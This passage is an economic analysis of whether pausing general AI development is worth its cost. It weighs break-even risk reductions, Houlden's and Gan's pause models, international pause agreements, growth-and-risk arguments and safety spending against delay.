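In 2025, several people who follow AI closely argued online about how much existential risk they would accept to get general AI a year sooner. Existential risk is broader than catastrophe as defined here, because it includes humans permanently losing control but surviving. A supporter of a safety pause put the limit at 0.1 percentage points. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept that much and suggested 0.01 points. A sceptic of pauses thought that common-sense values put the limit closer to 1 point.

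People reached these break-evens by judgement. With γ at 1.5, the income-only formulas give a break-even of 0.01 points if AI permanently raises growth by a tenth of a point, and roughly 0.1 points if growth reaches 3.5%. No growth rate gives the sceptic's figure of 1 point, which requires longer lives as well as higher incomes.

They did indeed argue about longer lives. Someone who cared only about preventing the deaths that occur during a year's wait might accept a risk of up to about 0.7 points. The supporter thought most people would accept much less, because they care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. The sceptic replied that societies spend heavily on health care and almost nothing on preventing extinction, while governments run up debt and birth rates fall. The supporter answered that societies spend little on ageing either, but partly conceded when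 the sceptic pointed out how much ordinary medicine does for older people.

The supporter's limit of 0.1 points also includes an allowance for things going wrong during the wait. A war or pandemic might leave worse people in charge of AI, and the supporter put the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year. When the supporter counted only the people who would die while waiting, the limit fell to 0.002 points. In a break-even calculation, the danger of a shock should be subtracted from the estimate of how much risk a delay removes, and raising the break-even as well would count it twice.

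They disagreed even more about what a delay would achieve. The supporter thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would allow far more safety work. The sceptic doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, but admitted giving little justification for this.

In a related discussion, an opponent of pausing rejected a five-year delay that would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points but was willing to consider one that would cut it by 10. Two people replied that they expected a cut of about 10 points. The growth forecast hardly matters for reductions this small or this large. A cut of 0.001 points is too small to justify a five-year delay even under Acemoglu's forecast, while a cut of 10 points would justify it at 30% growth under any of the curvatures in the tables. The value of halving the risk depends on the starting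 level, since halving removes 10 points from a risk of 20% but only half a point from a risk of 1%.

### A pause in Jones's model

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden adds a pause to Jones's model of an AI that people run for some years and then switch off. The AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows at 2% during the pause. Houlden finds that the pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause gains 3.27% of the value of the future. When it reduces welfare, the loss is around 0.4%.

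The losses at high curvature are hard to explain. With γ at 2, people following Jones's rule would run this AI for about five years, with a total risk of 4.8%. Lowering the annual risk to 0.9% would cut the total to about 4.4%, a fall of nearly half a percentage point. The income-only break-even for a half-year pause is about 0.12 points, so the pause should easily be worthwhile.

Houlden also looks for the best length of pause when waiting lowers the annual risk by 10% or 20% a year. In the published table, the best choice is no pause in many cases and a pause of five or 13 years in others. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind this table had an error: it produced answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. Corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the table, so the original table should not be used as evidence that pausing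 is rarely worthwhile.

### When computing power keeps growing

Houlden assumes that safety improves with time. Gan models how this might happen, separating the danger of having a powerful AI in use from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the danger of training while it lasts, but the AI already in use stays dangerous, becoming less so as safety research advances.

Gan assumes the model's headline risks rather than deriving them. They come from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, at 75% if AI development continues at full speed and 40% under strict regulation. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to lower the risk from 75% to 40%.

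The formula is still useful for trying other assumptions. This table applies it to lower starting risks and to safety research that is a tenth as productive.

| Risk without a pause | After a one-year pause, Gan's productivity | After a one-year pause, a tenth of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 72% |
| 25% | 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

If the risk starts at 5%, the pause lowers it by 3.1 percentage points with productive research and 0.4 points with weak research. The 3.1-point reduction would justify a year's delay under any growth forecast in the income-only tables. The 0.4-point reduction is just short of the 0.42 points needed for 30% growth with γ at 1.5. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

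That calculation assumes that computing power stays constant during the pause, but companies would probably keep installing chips, as they do in Gan's scenario. This can make a pause safer even if safety research achieves nothing. A company that pauses for a year at the start has a fairly weak model while it waits. When it resumes, it has four times the computing power, so it passes quickly through the stages where its models are most dangerous. Such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points.

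The same year-long pause raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing and the pause starts after about month 13 of the 18-month scenario. The company would spend that year with a dangerous model, which outweighs the time it saves later.

Slowing down can also make catastrophe more likely. If a rule cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power and safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every stage. Making researchers work with older models raises it by 16.8 percentage points. That rule slows development most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

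The benefit of catching up quickly depends on Gan's assumption that each advance carries the same danger however fast it happens. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, a company that comes out of a pause with a large stock of unused chips could be more dangerous than one that never stopped.

When safety research is productive, an early pause is usually better, because what is learned can be used to make every later model safer. If the company moves its research computing power to safety for the first year, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. A later start is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. With both effects included, the best time to start is around month nine.

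### When another country might keep going

A country that pauses alone may let a rival overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% after one year, 7% after two, 2.3% after three and 1.5% after four, so each additional year reduces the risk by less.

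These figures depend on the 75% and 40% judgements. They also assume that the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until its own development is complete, the chance of catastrophe is 79% with a two-year mutual pause and 99% with a race.

An agreement must also last long enough to produce the reduction. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips by then. Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends this to 31.8 months.

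Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the example shows a gap between the pause that a model recommends and the one that governments would keep. Cooperation is also harder when the danger is smaller. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75% and the monitoring cost is the same, the agreement loses support almost immediately. A user who thinks a three-year pause would remove most of the risk, but expects it to collapse after one year, should count only the first year's reduction and subtract any danger from the race that follows.

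### Whether faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology will usually make long-run survival less likely. If today's technology carries a 0.1% annual risk of ending civilisation for 50 years, until better technology makes people safe, the total risk is about 5%. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the dangerous period to 25 years and reduce the total risk to about 2.5%.

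Wealth strengthens the argument, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. With γ above 1, this can make the annual risk rise and then fall towards zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, the annual risk is now about 0.1%, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a one-year standstill would lower it by about 0.07 points, far more than the 0.0026-point break-even for Acemoglu's forecast.

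The argument needs several conditions:

- The danger comes from technologies that exist, more than from the act of developing them.
- Later technology, or the policy that wealth pays for, eventually makes the annual risk fall towards zero.
- Progress speeds up evenly, so that protective technologies arrive sooner too.
- Governments respond to danger sensibly, at least in the end.

General AI fits the first condition poorly. In Jones's model, the danger comes from the launch itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in such cases, reaching the risky step sooner does not change the total risk. Moving faster increases the total risk if several risky steps are more dangerous when taken together than one after another.

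The strongest objection concerns the third condition, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of it. Suppose safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast other technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous technology then brings each stage forward to a time when people are less prepared, and a large enough acceleration can reduce a good chance of survival to zero. Supporters of a pause have this case in mind, since they want to hold back general AI while safety research, medicine and narrow AI continue. The argument against delay is much stronger when applied to a slowdown of all technology, or to a pause that also stops safety research.

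The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* makes the more measured claim that some rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and that this rate is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk. That claim is compatible with delaying one technology if the rest of the economy keeps advancing.

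Growiec and Prettner model the opposite case, an economy run by AI in which no one acts to reduce the danger, so the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When γ is above 1, people should accept very little of this risk, however fast the economy grows. The two papers differ mainly in whether anyone spends the new wealth on safety.

### Comparing delay with spending

A delay that breaks even is still a poor choice if spending money would reduce the risk by the same amount for less. In a 2025 paper on AI risk, Jones estimates how much would be worth spending. The central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. In 65.1% of them, spending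 at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly because the risk is small and hard to reduce.

Comparing the costs and benefits in dollars casts doubt on these results. In the central case, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 draft appears to count the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the cost. If the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%, the same spending would lower it by 3.3 points, worth about $330,000 per person, and would be a good investment.

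Jones's assumptions about what money can achieve still allow a comparison between delay and spending. In the central case, about 1.6 years of GDP buys a reduction of 0.33 points. A year's delay that achieved the same reduction would be far cheaper under Acemoglu's forecast, costing less than 0.01 years of consumption. With permanent 30% growth, it would cost 0.875 years when γ is 2, still less than spending, but 14 years when γ is 1, far more than spending.

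Making AI safer can take both money and time. Houlden points out that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to make AI safer. Some research, such as watching how a deployed model behaves over many months, takes time however much is spent, while other work, such as security at data centres, may depend mainly on money. The comparison should therefore use the combination of spending and delay that achieves a given level of safety with the smallest total loss.

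### Three users with the same estimate of risk

Suppose three people each think a year's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. This invented figure is far below what Gan's assumptions imply and far above what the sceptics expect. All three set γ at 1.5, count only income, and think the present risk is low. The person with a mixed forecast gives Acemoglu's forecast a 90% chance and permanent 30% growth a 10% chance, and expects the delay to reduce the risk equally in both cases.

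| Forecast | Break-even, in points | Reduction from a year's delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.0026 | 0.2 | wait |
| Explosive | 0.42 | 0.2 | launch |
| Mixture | 0.05 | 0.2 | wait |

On the modest forecast, the reduction in risk is almost 80 times the break-even, so this person should wait under any reasonable curvature. If each further year removed half as much risk as the one before, waiting would stay worthwhile for seven years. Removing 0.2 points of risk through spending instead would take about 0.74 years of GDP on Jones's central assumptions, while the delay gives up less than 0.01 years of consumption. If this person also expected general AI to halve the death rate, the break-even would rise to about half a point and launching would be better.

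Under the explosive forecast, the delay reduces the risk by less than half of the break-even amount. It also falls short with γ at 2, where the break-even is 0.25 points. The delay gives up about 1.65 years of consumption, more than twice the 0.74 years given up if spending achieves the same reduction. That reduction is worth about 0.78 years, so spending would be barely worthwhile, provided the money could take effect before the launch. If the present risk were above about 11%, the break-even would fall below 0.2 points and this person should wait.

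**The mixture.** This person should wait, although the decision is less secure. With γ at 2 the break-even falls to 0.029 points, but with γ at 1 it rises to 0.34 and launching is better. If each year removed half as much risk as the last, two years of waiting would be worthwhile and a third would almost exactly break even. The decision also depends on which growth outcome carries the risk. If the 0.2-point cut applied only when growth turned out to be explosive, the break-even would be 0.44 points and this person should launch. If a cut confined to that case instead lowered the overall risk by 0.2 points, the risk in the explosive case would fall by 2 points, and waiting would be clearly worthwhile.
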